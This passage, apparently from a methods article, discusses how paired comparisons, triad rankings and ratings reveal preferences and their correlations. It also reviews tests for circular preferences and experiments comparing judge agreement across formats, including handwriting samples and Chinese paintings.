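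Paired comparisons of three items give too few numbers to determine the means and correlations, but rankings give enough. Only differences between items affect choices, so the unknowns are two differences between means and three spreads, less one because the unit is arbitrary. That leaves four unknowns, and pairs give only three percentages. Rankings give six percentages that add up to 100, so five of them are independent. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these determine the means and correlations uniquely. The differences between three values can be plotted on a plane, which three lines through one point cut into six slices, one for each ranking. A pair percentage gives the share of people on one side of a line, while the ranking percentages give the share in every slice.

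For sets of more than three items, researchers solve each group of three in its own units and then convert the groups to a common unit. For instance, the triads A-B-C and A-B-D both measure how much the difference between A and B varies across people, so researchers can rescale one triad to match the other.

Best-of-three and pair choices together contain the same information as full rankings, so judges do not have to rank all three items. The share who rank A-B-C equals the share who choose B over C in a pair, minus the share who pick B as the best of three. This works even if different people answer the two kinds of question. With exactly three items, best-of-three choices alone would not be enough, since they give only two independent numbers for the four unknowns.

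Even full rankings can fit two quite different patterns of preference, because adding the same random amount to all of a person's latent values doesn't change their choices. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and all spreads are equal, C is best for 43% of people. If tastes for all three are independent but C is divisive, with three times the spread of the others, C is again best for 43%, and all the other ranking percentages match too. A researcher needs information beyond the rankings to tell whether A and B are similar or C is divisive.

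Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a person's liking for an item is a weighted sum of its features. For pairs, they give a short proof. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every pair ties, whatever the weights are. A population split evenly between preferring long and short answers therefore gives the same pair percentages as one split evenly over tone. A choice among a short, a medium and a long answer can distinguish the two populations. If people feel strongly about length, hardly anyone in the first population picks the medium answer, while a third of people in the second do. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 econometrics theorem to show that one choice among three per person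 is enough to recover the mix of tastes, given enough people and sufficiently varied items.

Pairs and triads can produce different winners. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equal groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. With the paper's values, the medium summary beats each of the others in pairs, though by only 50.3% to 49.7%. If the readers in each group instead pick the best of three according to Plackett-Luce, the medium summary gets 22% of the choices and the others get 39% each. The medium summary also has the lowest average value across the three groups.

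### How many rankings it takes

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give a method for estimating the means and correlations, and show that the number of rankings it needs is proportional to *k*²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Here *k* is the number of items and ε is the largest error allowed in any estimate. Doubling the number of items therefore roughly quadruples the rankings needed, because each pair of items has its own correlation. By comparison, it only doubles the judgements needed to estimate one latent value per item. They prove that the number of rankings cannot grow more slowly for any method with a fixed list of triads, since every two items must appear together in a number of triads proportional to 1/ε². A balanced design that shows each pair once therefore gives far too few rankings if only one judge completes it, but many judges can each complete it to provide more.

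The result describes how the required number of rankings grows, but it cannot be used to choose the size of a real study, because the formula also contains the factor γ⁻²⁴. Here γ is a lower limit on how often each of the six possible orders occurs for any three items. Since γ cannot exceed one sixth, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The method may need far fewer rankings in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

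### Tests on films, jokes and sushi

If correlations are useful, knowing some of a person's preferences should help to predict others. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested this by using each model to predict, from a person's ranking of four items, which of two further items that person would prefer. They compared a logit model, which has no correlations, with a normal model that learned correlations from either pairs or best-of-three choices. The table shows median accuracy for some of their tests.

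| Data | No correlations | Correlations from pairs | Correlations from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: equal means, strong correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Simulated: different means, no correlations | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Simulated: different means, random correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |
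| MovieLens films with at least 50,000 ratings | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Sushi, every person ranked every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |

The simulations match the theory. When all means are equal, pairs are useless and best-of-three choices work well. When there are no correlations, the model trained on pairs finds spurious ones and does worse than the model that assumes none.

The results on real data are much weaker. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report 16 combinations of dataset and item description, and the model trained on best-of-three choices beat the one trained on pairs in all of them, by one to five percentage points. But the model without correlations also beat the pair-trained model in all 16. To the nearest percentage point, the median for the model trained on best-of-three choices was higher than this simpler model's in one case (the sushi in the table), lower in one and the same in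 14. They call the improvement modest and explain that some items in these datasets are more popular than others, which any of the models can learn. So the tests are good evidence against estimating correlations from pairs, but only slight evidence that learning them from triads improves predictions.

Some of the correlations look sensible. Netflix users who liked *Spider-Man* tended to like *Spider-Man 2* (0.56), and those who liked *Memento* tended not to like *Pearl Harbor* (−0.41). Others are harder to explain, such as the correlation of 0.61 between *Father of the Bride Part II* and the James Bond film *GoldenEye* in the MovieLens data.

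Correlations may matter more when the aim is to choose a set of items. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the model without correlations picked fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The model trained on best-of-three choices replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which is divisive but popular with people who care less for tuna. More people found their favourite on this model's menus of two and three items than on those from the model without correlations.

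In these tests, the researchers derived both pair choices and best-of-three choices from existing ratings and rankings, rather than asking anyone to answer a triad. A best-of-three choice was therefore exactly as reliable as a pair choice from the same person.

### Several pair answers from one person

Paired comparisons can reveal correlations between tastes if each person answers more than one and the researcher keeps that person's answers together. Suppose each reader in the near-duplicate example answers two questions, C or A and C or B. If tastes are independent, C wins both for a third of readers. If A and B are near-duplicates, C wins both for half of them. A triad would give the same shares, provided each reader's tastes stay the same between the questions. Daskalakis says in MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* that correlations are impossible to find by looking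 at two things at a time. This is too broad, because the theorem concerns pooled percentages, with no record of which answers came from the same person.

Shirali and colleagues prove a version of this. Without information about who answered, no standard method of estimation can reliably recover how much preferences vary across people. With pairs of answers linked to the same person, a researcher can at least approximately estimate the variation. The simplest way is to ask each person the same question twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that lasting differences between people can then be measured from the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person contradicts an earlier answer. If a 50-50 split comes from two equal groups with firm opinions, different people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts an earlier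 answer. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50%. The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from that person's lasting taste, so judges who remember their first answer will seem to have firmer opinions than they do. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, and it covers one question at a time, not correlations between items.

Tests by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also suggest that linking each person's answers is enough. The tests included matrix completion, which learns each person's tastes from all of that person's ratings. On real data, its median accuracy was always within two percentage points of that of the model trained on best-of-three choices. But matrix completion needs many answers per person, so triads have an advantage when each person answers only once or the data are anonymous.

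This does not show that people rank three items more reliably than they compare two, because the theory assumes that a person's latent values are the same in both tasks. If a third item changes how people see the other two, that effect will wrongly appear as a correlation in the model. Careless answers also distort the results. If A and B have a true correlation of 0.8 in the example above but one person in five picks from the triad at random, C's share falls from 43% to 41%, and the estimated correlation falls to 0.68.

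## Repeated-choice experiments and circular preferences

A judge who compares every pair in a set may produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Preferences without cycles are transitive, so a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Most theories of choice assume transitivity, as does any model that gives each item one latent value. A cycle may show that the assumption is false for this judge, or it may come from one careless answer. Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about how to tell the difference.

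### Counting cycles

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the standard count in 1940. It needs only the number of comparisons that each item won. In any set of three without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with *w* wins is that top item in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 sets, one for each pair of items it beat. Adding these numbers up gives the sets without a cycle, and the remaining sets are the cycles:

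$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}$$

Here *n* is the number of items and $w_i$ is the number of wins for item *i*.

Suppose a judge compares all 21 pairs of seven answers, and answers A to G win 6, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 0 times. Of the 35 sets of three, 15 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 32 have no cycle, so the other three are cycles. The maximum number of cycles among *n* items is (*n*³ − *n*)/24 if *n* is odd and (*n*³ − 4*n*)/24 if it is even, so seven items allow at most 14. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by this maximum, or 1 − 3/14 = 0.79 in this example.

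A judge who tossed a coin for each choice would produce 8.75 cycles on average with seven items, and three or fewer only about 3% of the time. The judge in the example was therefore probably not guessing. The coefficient is easy to misread because, unlike with kappa, 0 does not indicate guessing. Coin-tossing gives an average coefficient of 0.375 with seven items and 0.14 with 21, so coefficients from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

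The count also exaggerates some mistakes. The judge above may have ranked the items in order from A to G and made one choice against that order, F over B. That choice creates all three cycles, because B beat C, D and E, and each of those beat F. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example with 102 items, where one reversed choice creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart in the order and 100 cycles if they are at opposite ends.

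Slater's *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons* (1961) proposed a different measure, the number of choices that contradict the best-fitting order. It equals 1 in both of these cases. It can also distinguish between judges with the same number of cycles. Suppose a second judge goes against the order A to G twice, by choosing D over B and F over D. The wins are again 6, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 0, and there are again three cycles, but Slater's measure is 2 because every order contradicts at least two of the choices.

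### Cycles from noise alone

A judge can have a stable order of preference and still produce cycles. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, with choice probabilities of 75%, 75% and 90%, the judge's answers to the three questions form a cycle 11% of the time. If the items were far enough apart to raise both 75% figures to 90%, the rate would be 2%. The rate of cycles therefore depends on how close the items are as well as on how careful the judge is.

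Because the Bradley-Terry model makes both directions of a cycle equally likely, some researchers have treated an excess of one direction as evidence of something other than noise. This test works only if the model describes the noise correctly. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes a person with one fixed order of preference, A-B-C, who errs on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% of choices between B and C, and 30% of choices between A and C. This person, whose preferences are not circular, produces the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A 24% of the time and the opposite cycle less than 1% of the time. The imbalance arises because one question is harder than the others, as might happen if its wording is confusing.

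### Tversky's gambles

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known evidence for real cycles. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Neighboring gambles differed by only 1 in 24 in the chance of winning and $1.40 in the prize. People might ignore such a small difference in the chance and choose the larger prize, but choose the better chance when comparing the two extreme gambles, where the difference is easy to see. Someone who follows this rule will have circular preferences even if they make no mistakes.

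Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to circular choices. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between to stop them from remembering their answers. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Some of the eight violated this condition, and Tversky concluded that individuals can have circular preferences.

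Regenwetter and colleagues think Tversky's evidence for circular preferences is much weaker than its reputation suggests. When a person is close to 50-50 between two options, they can easily pick the less preferred one in most of 20 trials by chance. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test, and only one violation of transitivity remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of this correction.

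### Why a majority can be circular when nobody is

Even a genuine violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that anyone has circular preferences. Suppose three readers rank the Moon answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is a cycle, although each reader's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and it can occur in any data that combine people with different preferences.

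A cycle can also appear when one person's choices are pooled over time. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a professor who always meets a student at the nearest of three places on campus. She teaches in a different building each day, so her order of preference is A-B-C on Mondays, B-C-A on Wednesdays and C-A-B on Fridays. Over the whole term, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in two thirds of cases, although her rule never changes and her choices on any single day contain no cycle.

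They therefore propose another test. At any moment, a person with an order agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Over many occasions, the three percentages must then add up to between 100% and 200%, however often the order changes. This condition is called the triangle inequality. The professor's percentages add up to exactly 200%, so she passes. A colleague who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time fails with 210%, even though his choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

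Six of Tversky's eight people fell outside the limits on this test, but chance could explain all but one of these violations. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets: updated versions of Tversky's gambles, cash gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches or film rentals. One student significantly exceeded the limits on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did on the prize gambles. In 107 further data sets that combined answers from different people, only four violations were significant, no more than a test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce by chance.

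The students' answers also confirm that counts of cycles are a poor guide. When cycles are counted separately within each of a student's 20 rounds, the student who failed the test had 29 cycles on Tversky's gambles and 46 on the equal-value ones. Twelve other sets of answers contained more than 29 cycles but did not fail significantly, including one with 49 that stayed completely within the limits.

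The new test cannot distinguish a person who switches between real orders from one who has no preferences and guesses. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair of five gambles will average 50 cycles over 20 rounds, yet the percentages for any three gambles will add up to about 150%, in the middle of the permitted range. Regenwetter and colleagues show that their test detects 77% of simulated violations drawn at random from everything outside the limits. It can therefore find large violations, but a pass is weak evidence that a person has ordered preferences.

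### When both tests give the wrong answer

Birnbaum objects to the triangle inequality for a different reason. The percentages of the colleague who fails it, 90%, 90% and 30%, match those of the person in his own example, who has one fixed order but errs 10%, 10% and 30% of the time on the three questions. The model used by Regenwetter and colleagues does not allow for such errors, because it treats every answer as what the person preferred at that moment. The same figures therefore indicate irrational preferences under their model, but are explained by a stable order and ordinary mistakes under Birnbaum's.

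The tests can also miss real cycles. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) describes a group in which a third of the people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Another third have the opposite cycle, and the rest have the order A-B-C. The two cycles cancel each other out, so two-thirds of the group prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, as could happen if no one had circular preferences. The table compares these cases.

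| Who answers | A over B | B over C | C over A | Total | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups with the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B | 67% | 67% | 67% | 200% | Fails | Holds |
| One person with the order A-B-C and unequal error rates | 90% | 90% | 30% | 210% | Holds | Fails |
| Equal groups with two opposite cycles and the order A-B-C | 67% | 67% | 33% | 167% | Holds | Holds |
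| Coin-tossers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% | Holds | Holds |

Only the third row contains people with circular preferences, yet its percentages pass both tests. Collecting more answers would not reveal the circularity, because these are the true percentages, not estimates from a small sample. To detect it, a researcher needs to know which answers came from the same person on the same occasion.

### Asking the same question twice

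Birnbaum's solution, the true-and-error model, is to ask each person every question at least twice within a short session. Birnbaum assumes that real preferences do not change during the session, so a person who switches answers must have made an error. The two answers differ when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*) if the error rate is *e*. A switching rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%. Each question can have its own error rate.

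Repetition helps because cycles caused by noise seldom repeat. The judge with choice probabilities of 75%, 75% and 90% makes a cycle 11% of the time, but makes the same cycle twice in a row only 0.6% of the time if the errors are independent. Three items allow eight patterns of choices: six orders and two cycles. The model estimates how many people truly hold each pattern from how often people give it twice and which patterns they switch to.

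The model's main assumption, that people's tastes don't change from minute to minute, is open to question. If they do, the model wrongly treats the changes as errors. If people remember their first answers and repeat them, a cycle that began as a mistake will look like a real preference. Birnbaum therefore recommends mixing the repeated questions in with many others.

### Gambles built to produce cycles

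In 2018, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna designed gambles that give people a better reason for circular choices than Tversky's small differences. In one example, gamble A pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, B always pays £10, and C pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal probability. If someone plays two of them separately, A pays more than B two thirds of the time, B pays more than C two thirds of the time, and C pays more than A five ninths of the time. Anyone who picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

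In the experiment, 100 people chose between pairs of gambles from 11 sets of three such gambles, making each choice twice. People did produce cycles, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In the example above, 26 people chose B over A, C over B and A over C both times, and nobody made the predicted cycle both times. Regret theory, in which people try to avoid missing out on a larger prize, can explain this direction.

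Birnbaum applied the true-and-error model to these data and found convincing evidence of this opposite cycle in three of the 11 sets, where an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of people truly held it. The average estimate over all 11 sets was 18%. The 51% is less certain because it comes from the example above, where the model fitted badly. In the first round, 59 people showed the more common cycle and nobody showed the predicted one, but in the second round 39 showed the more common cycle and 18 the predicted one. The model assumes that people's real preferences are the same in both rounds, but between the rounds Butler and Pogrebna asked everyone to rank the three gambles, which may have changed how people thought about them. Still, 26 people showed the more common cycle in both rounds, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

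Birnbaum's 2021 experiment used gambles of the same design to test whether a few people have circular preferences all the time or many people have them occasionally. Each of 22 people answered every question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most people's answers were consistent with transitive preferences, but seven people showed significant evidence of circular patterns at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their real preferences had changed during the study.

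These changes were gradual. For 21 of the 22 people, answers differed more between sessions far apart than between sessions close together. This is a problem for the test used by Regenwetter and colleagues, which calculates statistical significance as if every answer were an independent draw. They had put other gambles between repeated questions to make independence more realistic, but that cannot prevent a slow drift over weeks.

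These studies support the view that some people have real circular preferences, though mainly among gambles that researchers designed to produce them. We can't infer from the seven in 22 how many people would have circular preferences about exam answers or bottled water. After the corrections, Tversky's gambles provide very little evidence of circular preferences.

Choices between payments at different times may also produce circular preferences. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, studied people who choose future payment A over future payment B but put a higher immediate cash value on B. Valuing one payment at a time is similar to rating it, so these people give one order in a paired comparison and the opposite order when they assign numbers. Li and Loomes dispute the 1990 argument by Tversky and others that biased valuation was the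 main cause of these reversals. They found substantial levels of circular choice, and people also gave both payments cash values higher than their choices implied.

### Everyday goods and sums of money

The 1998 experiment by Peterson and Brown is closer to ordinary use of paired comparison, which usually isn't meant to provoke cycles. They concluded that its data support transitivity. A later working paper by Kingsley (2006), *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, gives detailed figures for 327 students at Colorado State University. The students compared four private goods, such as a restaurant meal, and six public ones, such as a wildlife refuge or cleaner air in the city, with one another and with 11 sums of money from $1 to $700. Each student made 155 choices, for a total of 50,685.

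To find the inconsistent choices, a computer program ranked each student's items by number of wins and flagged the choices that went against this ranking. It flagged 3,688 choices (7.3%), or about 11 per student. In simulations with the same number of items, only about 72% of the flagged choices went against the simulated person's true order.

The program then showed the student all the flagged choices again, along with ten consistent ones, without announcing the retest. Students switched 61% of the inconsistent choices but only 9% of the consistent ones. The pattern was nearly the same for every kind of choice. If the consistent choices in the retest were typical, students would make the same choice about 87% of the time on an immediate retest of all the choices.

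Noise alone would produce a switching rate similar to the 61%, so that figure is weak evidence that students were correcting mistakes. The program selects choices in which the less preferred item won. If a student answers again with the same preferences and the same amount of noise, the more preferred item should win more than half the time, and the choice will appear corrected. The 39% of choices that students did not switch are also poor evidence of real cycles, because a person choosing between two nearly equal items will repeat even an accidental choice almost half the time.

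Inconsistent choices were most common between items that were close together, as a noise model predicts. Kingsley measures closeness by the difference in the number of wins. He estimates that at the start of the session, roughly 28% of choices not involving public goods were inconsistent when the items differed by one win, and 7% when they differed by five. By the end, the figures were about 19% and 4%.

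He also reports that students unexpectedly seemed less likely to switch their inconsistent choices on the retest when the items were far apart. This might suggest that some of those choices were real preferences. But the published estimates for this analysis cannot be quite right, because they imply that students would switch at most 52% of their inconsistent choices, and they switched 61%.

The kind of item modestly affected consistency. Based on Kingsley's counts, 6.4% of choices between a private good and money were inconsistent, compared with 9.5% of choices between a private and a public good. *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods* (Brown, Kingsley and colleagues, 2008) similarly found, in a large set of such choices, that choices between a good and money were more reliable than choices between two goods, and that choices about public goods were slightly less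 reliable than choices about private ones.

### Practice within a session

Both analyses also found that people became more consistent as they made more choices. Kingsley estimated how much the perceived value of an item varied from choice to choice. For private goods, the standard deviation was about $508 at the first choice, $234 at the tenth and $205 at the last. For public goods, it fell from about $704 to $403 and then $372. These amounts are large because the model assumes that all students value each good equally, so real differences between students count as noise. But those differences would not shrink during a session, so they cannot explain the decline.

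The exact timing is less certain. Kingsley chose a formula that forces nearly all the improvement to come early, although he chose it after looking at the general shape of the data. When he replaced the inconsistent answers with the students' retest answers, the decline was no longer significant, as he would expect if the early answers were the noisy ones.

Kingsley interprets the improvement as people working out what they want. Brown and colleagues likewise suggest that people start with imprecise preferences and refine them by expressing them. The results are consistent with this account, but also with people merely getting used to the task or settling on a simple rule, such as always choosing money above a certain amount. Such a rule makes answers more consistent without making them better reflect what the person values. Whatever the explanation, a researcher can reduce noise by starting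 with a few practice questions, and should randomise the order of the rest so that the noisiest answers do not all concern the same items.

Consistency also depends on how people choose. In *In Search of Homo Economicus*, Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009) ran five experiments in which people chose between pairs of products under conditions that encouraged them to rely on their emotions to different degrees. Preferences were more consistent when people relied more on emotion. Telling people to think hard about every choice may therefore not reduce the number of cycles.

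### Why cycle counts cannot compare formats

A single set of ratings cannot contain a cycle, so random scores for seven Moon answers would look perfectly consistent if judged by their number of cycles. 21 paired choices made by coin toss would look inconsistent by the same measure, although neither the scores nor the choices contain any information about the answers.

Comparing paired choices with ratings by counting contradictions is unfair even to careful judges. In paired comparisons, a judge considers item A afresh in each pair, and those impressions may conflict. On a rating scale, the judge rates A once, and that rating fixes its position relative to every other item. A mistaken rating puts A in the wrong place in the ranking without producing a contradiction.

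Ratings can conflict with each other only if the judge gives them more than once. If three rounds of ratings put the answers in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the majority over the three rounds is circular, just as it was for the three readers. A fair comparison of consistency therefore has to repeat both the choices and the ratings, and use a common measure for both. One possible measure is how often the preferred item in a pair changes between the first and second occasion, where the preferred item is the one the judge chose or the one with the better rating. The 37% of ratings that changed in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's retest cannot be compared directly with the estimated 13% of choices that would switch in Peterson and Brown's, because a word whose score moves from 6 to 7 may keep its position relative to most other words. The researcher must also decide how to count tied ratings.

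## Experiments comparing agreement under pairs and ratings

Researchers can use agreement between judges, but not cycle counts, to compare pairs with ratings. The comparison requires the same people to judge the same items in both formats, and the same statistic for each. In most experiments of this kind, judges agree more when they compare pairs. Part of this advantage comes from how often judges look at each item, how the researcher treats ties and which task comes first.

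### Handwriting samples

In *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* (1930), Hevner had 370 American students judge handwritten copies of the phrase "A very good explanation". Each student sorted 72 samples into eleven piles from best to worst, ranked 20 of them, and compared the same 20 in all 190 possible pairs. Sorting into eleven piles amounts to using an eleven-point rating scale with the other samples in view.

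Hevner used Thurstone's Case V to turn the paired choices and the rankings into distances. The two sets of values fell on a straight line when plotted against each other, so the formats agreed on the distances between samples as well as on their order. One scale was about 18% longer than the other, but this is only a difference of unit. For the piles, she used the median pile of each sample, and these values formed a curve when plotted against either of the others. She attributed this partly to an "end effect", in which scores bunch up near the ends of the scale because judges can't place a sample beyond the first or last pile.

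She concluded that pairs and rankings were better than piles, mainly because she could check their consistency but not that of piles. She checked it by testing how well the estimated distances reproduced the percentage of students who chose one sample over another. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for pairs and 1.2 for rankings. These errors show that Thurstone's model fits, but they don't measure how much the students agreed with each other, and she gives no coefficient for that. Statistics in 1930 had no such test for piles, so the lack of one isn't evidence that students sorted badly.

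### Fifteen experts and 150 Chinese paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a much more detailed comparison, PPAINT, in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five per category, judged 50 flower-and-bird paintings, 50 landscapes and 50 figure paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on each quality, which produced 3,750 ratings. After two days' rest, they compared the paintings in pairs on the same qualities, with ties allowed, and made 45,900 judgements.

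The experts saw 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category. Any two paintings were either compared directly or both compared with the same third painting. Zhao and colleagues also had an AI model compare all the pairs, and found that half of its choices gave nearly the same order as the full set (a correlation of 0.986).

To calculate agreement, the researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings. Ratings give a ranking directly, though one with many ties. For pairs, they used the Elo system from chess, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each comparison, with larger changes when the result is unexpected. The table shows averages over the 15 combinations of category and quality.

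| Measure | Pairs | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five experts' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between the rankings of two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Correlation between two experts' rankings (Spearman) | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Correlation between two experts' rankings (Kendall's tau) | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Overlap in the top ten after removing one expert | 86% | 71% |
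| Pairs on which all five experts agreed* | 42% | 29% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa)* | 0.373 | 0.306 |

*For these rows, the researchers converted ratings into choices by checking which painting had the higher score.

Pairs did better on every measure, and Kendall's W was higher for pairs in 14 of the 15 combinations. These results are not independent, because they come from only three panels and each expert judged all five qualities of a painting together. The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, which fits the idea that comparing helps most when the criteria are vague.

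The advantage is clear in Spearman's correlation but almost vanishes in Kendall's tau, although both compare the same rankings. This is probably because the usual version of tau mostly leaves out tied items, and an expert who puts 50 paintings on five levels ties many of them.

The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though Zhao and colleagues showed everyone reference paintings for each score and kept them available throughout the session. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Harsh scoring alone cannot lower Kendall's W, which depends only on order, but heavy use of the extremes can, because it creates ties. An expert who scored half the paintings 1 and the other half 5 could reach a correlation of at most 0.87 with a complete ranking. A finer scale might therefore reduce the gap in agreement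 between pairs and ratings.

### Twenty-four looks against one

For each quality, an expert judged 612 pairs drawn from 50 paintings, so they compared each painting about 24 times but rated it only once. A careless rating leaves the painting with the wrong score. A careless choice in a pair matters much less, because about 23 other choices about the same painting outweigh it.

This alone could explain the difference in the rankings. The correlation between two experts was 0.62 for ratings and 0.74 for pairs. If 16% of the variation in the ratings were momentary error, removing it would raise the correlation for ratings to 0.74, and comparing would have no advantage of its own. Zhao and colleagues repeated some questions in both sessions to measure such errors. Experts gave the same answer to 78% to 93% of repeated pairs, but the paper has no matching figure for repeated ratings.

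Two controls address the imbalance. In one, the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, so that both formats had the same number of outcomes. Kappa was higher for pairs in 12 of the 15 combinations (see the last two rows of the table). The experts had still looked at each painting about 24 times when comparing pairs and only once when rating. But the two measures in those rows compare single answers, so the extra looks cannot average out errors as they do in a ranking. This control is therefore the study's best evidence that comparing itself improves agreement.

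Ties still complicate the comparison between pairs and ratings. When an expert rates 50 paintings using five scores, at least 18% of all pairs are tied, and more if the expert uses some scores more often than others. In the pair task, experts called between 0% and 26% of pairs a tie. If one expert gives two paintings the same score and another gives them different scores, the experts count as disagreeing, although they might have made the same choice if asked to compare the paintings directly.

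The other control equalised the number of experts. One expert's pair ranking correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's, compared with 0.791 for one expert's ratings and 0.910 for three experts' ratings. The pair result is roughly midway between the two rating results, although Zhao and colleagues describe one expert's pairs as comparable to three experts' ratings. This control also doesn't remove the 24 looks.

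The paired comparisons took about 108 expert-hours and the ratings about 7. By the standard formula for averaging judges, ratings from nine experts per category would be roughly as reliable as paired comparisons from five, and would take about 13 hours in total. So even if experts are better at comparing than at scoring, a researcher with a fixed number of expert-hours might get a more reliable ranking from ratings.

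The order of the tasks could also have favoured pairs. Every expert had studied and scored all the paintings before comparing any of them, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of familiarity. In Peterson and Brown's data, students became more consistent with practice, and the experts could have done so too.

Every expert chose painting A in more than half of the comparisons, from 53% to 70%, even though ties were allowed. If the paintings were placed at random and the experts had no preference for either side, they should have chosen A at most 50% of the time on average. The better painting may have been A more often. If instead the experts favoured A's side and all saw each pair in the same arrangement, their shared bias would have raised their agreement.

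### Anchoring the ranking to a scale

Zhao and colleagues used the paired choices to order the paintings and the ratings to set the zero point and unit of the scale, which paired choices don't determine. As anchors for each category and quality, they chose up to two paintings at each of the scores 2, 3 and 4, picking those on which the experts' ratings differed least. They left out 1 and 5 because scores are distorted at the ends of the scale.

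Each anchor has a target value, and the targets for neighbouring scores are 400 Elo points apart. The computer works through all the paired choices 150 times. After each round, it moves every anchor 15% of the way back towards its target. An anchor that the experts scored 4 therefore stays roughly 400 points above one they scored 3, while the choices determine where the other paintings fall. The last step converts each Elo value *q* into a score *s* between 1 and 5:

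$$s = 1 + \frac{4}{1+e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

The researchers chose *a* and *b* to fit the anchors from all 15 combinations at once. In the Moon example, if all the teachers agree that answer B deserves a 4 and D a 2, and the paired choices place C halfway between them, C gets a 3.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. With anchors, the two methods gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 points without them. Their rankings were nearly identical both with anchors (a correlation of 0.995) and without (0.999), so the anchors brought the scores closer together but not the rankings. This shows that the choice of formula makes little difference, but not that the scores are correct, because both methods used the same choices and the same anchors.

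The five experts also cannot all have agreed on every anchor. They gave identical scores in only 5.7% of cases, or about 43 out of 750, but the 15 combinations needed at least 45 anchors in total. Different panels scored the three categories, so a 4 for a landscape means the same as a 4 for a figure painting only if the panels applied the levels in the same way. Zhao and colleagues say that the anchors define a scale the experts agreed on, not a universal one.

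### Gestures and image captions

In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) avoided two of PPAINT's problems. They asked 100 people how human-like a talking computer character's gestures were. Each person judged the same ten pairs of videos twice, once by choosing the more human-like video or calling the two equal, and once by rating each video from 1 to 5. Everyone therefore evaluated each video once per format. Some people started with pairs and others with ratings, in balanced numbers.

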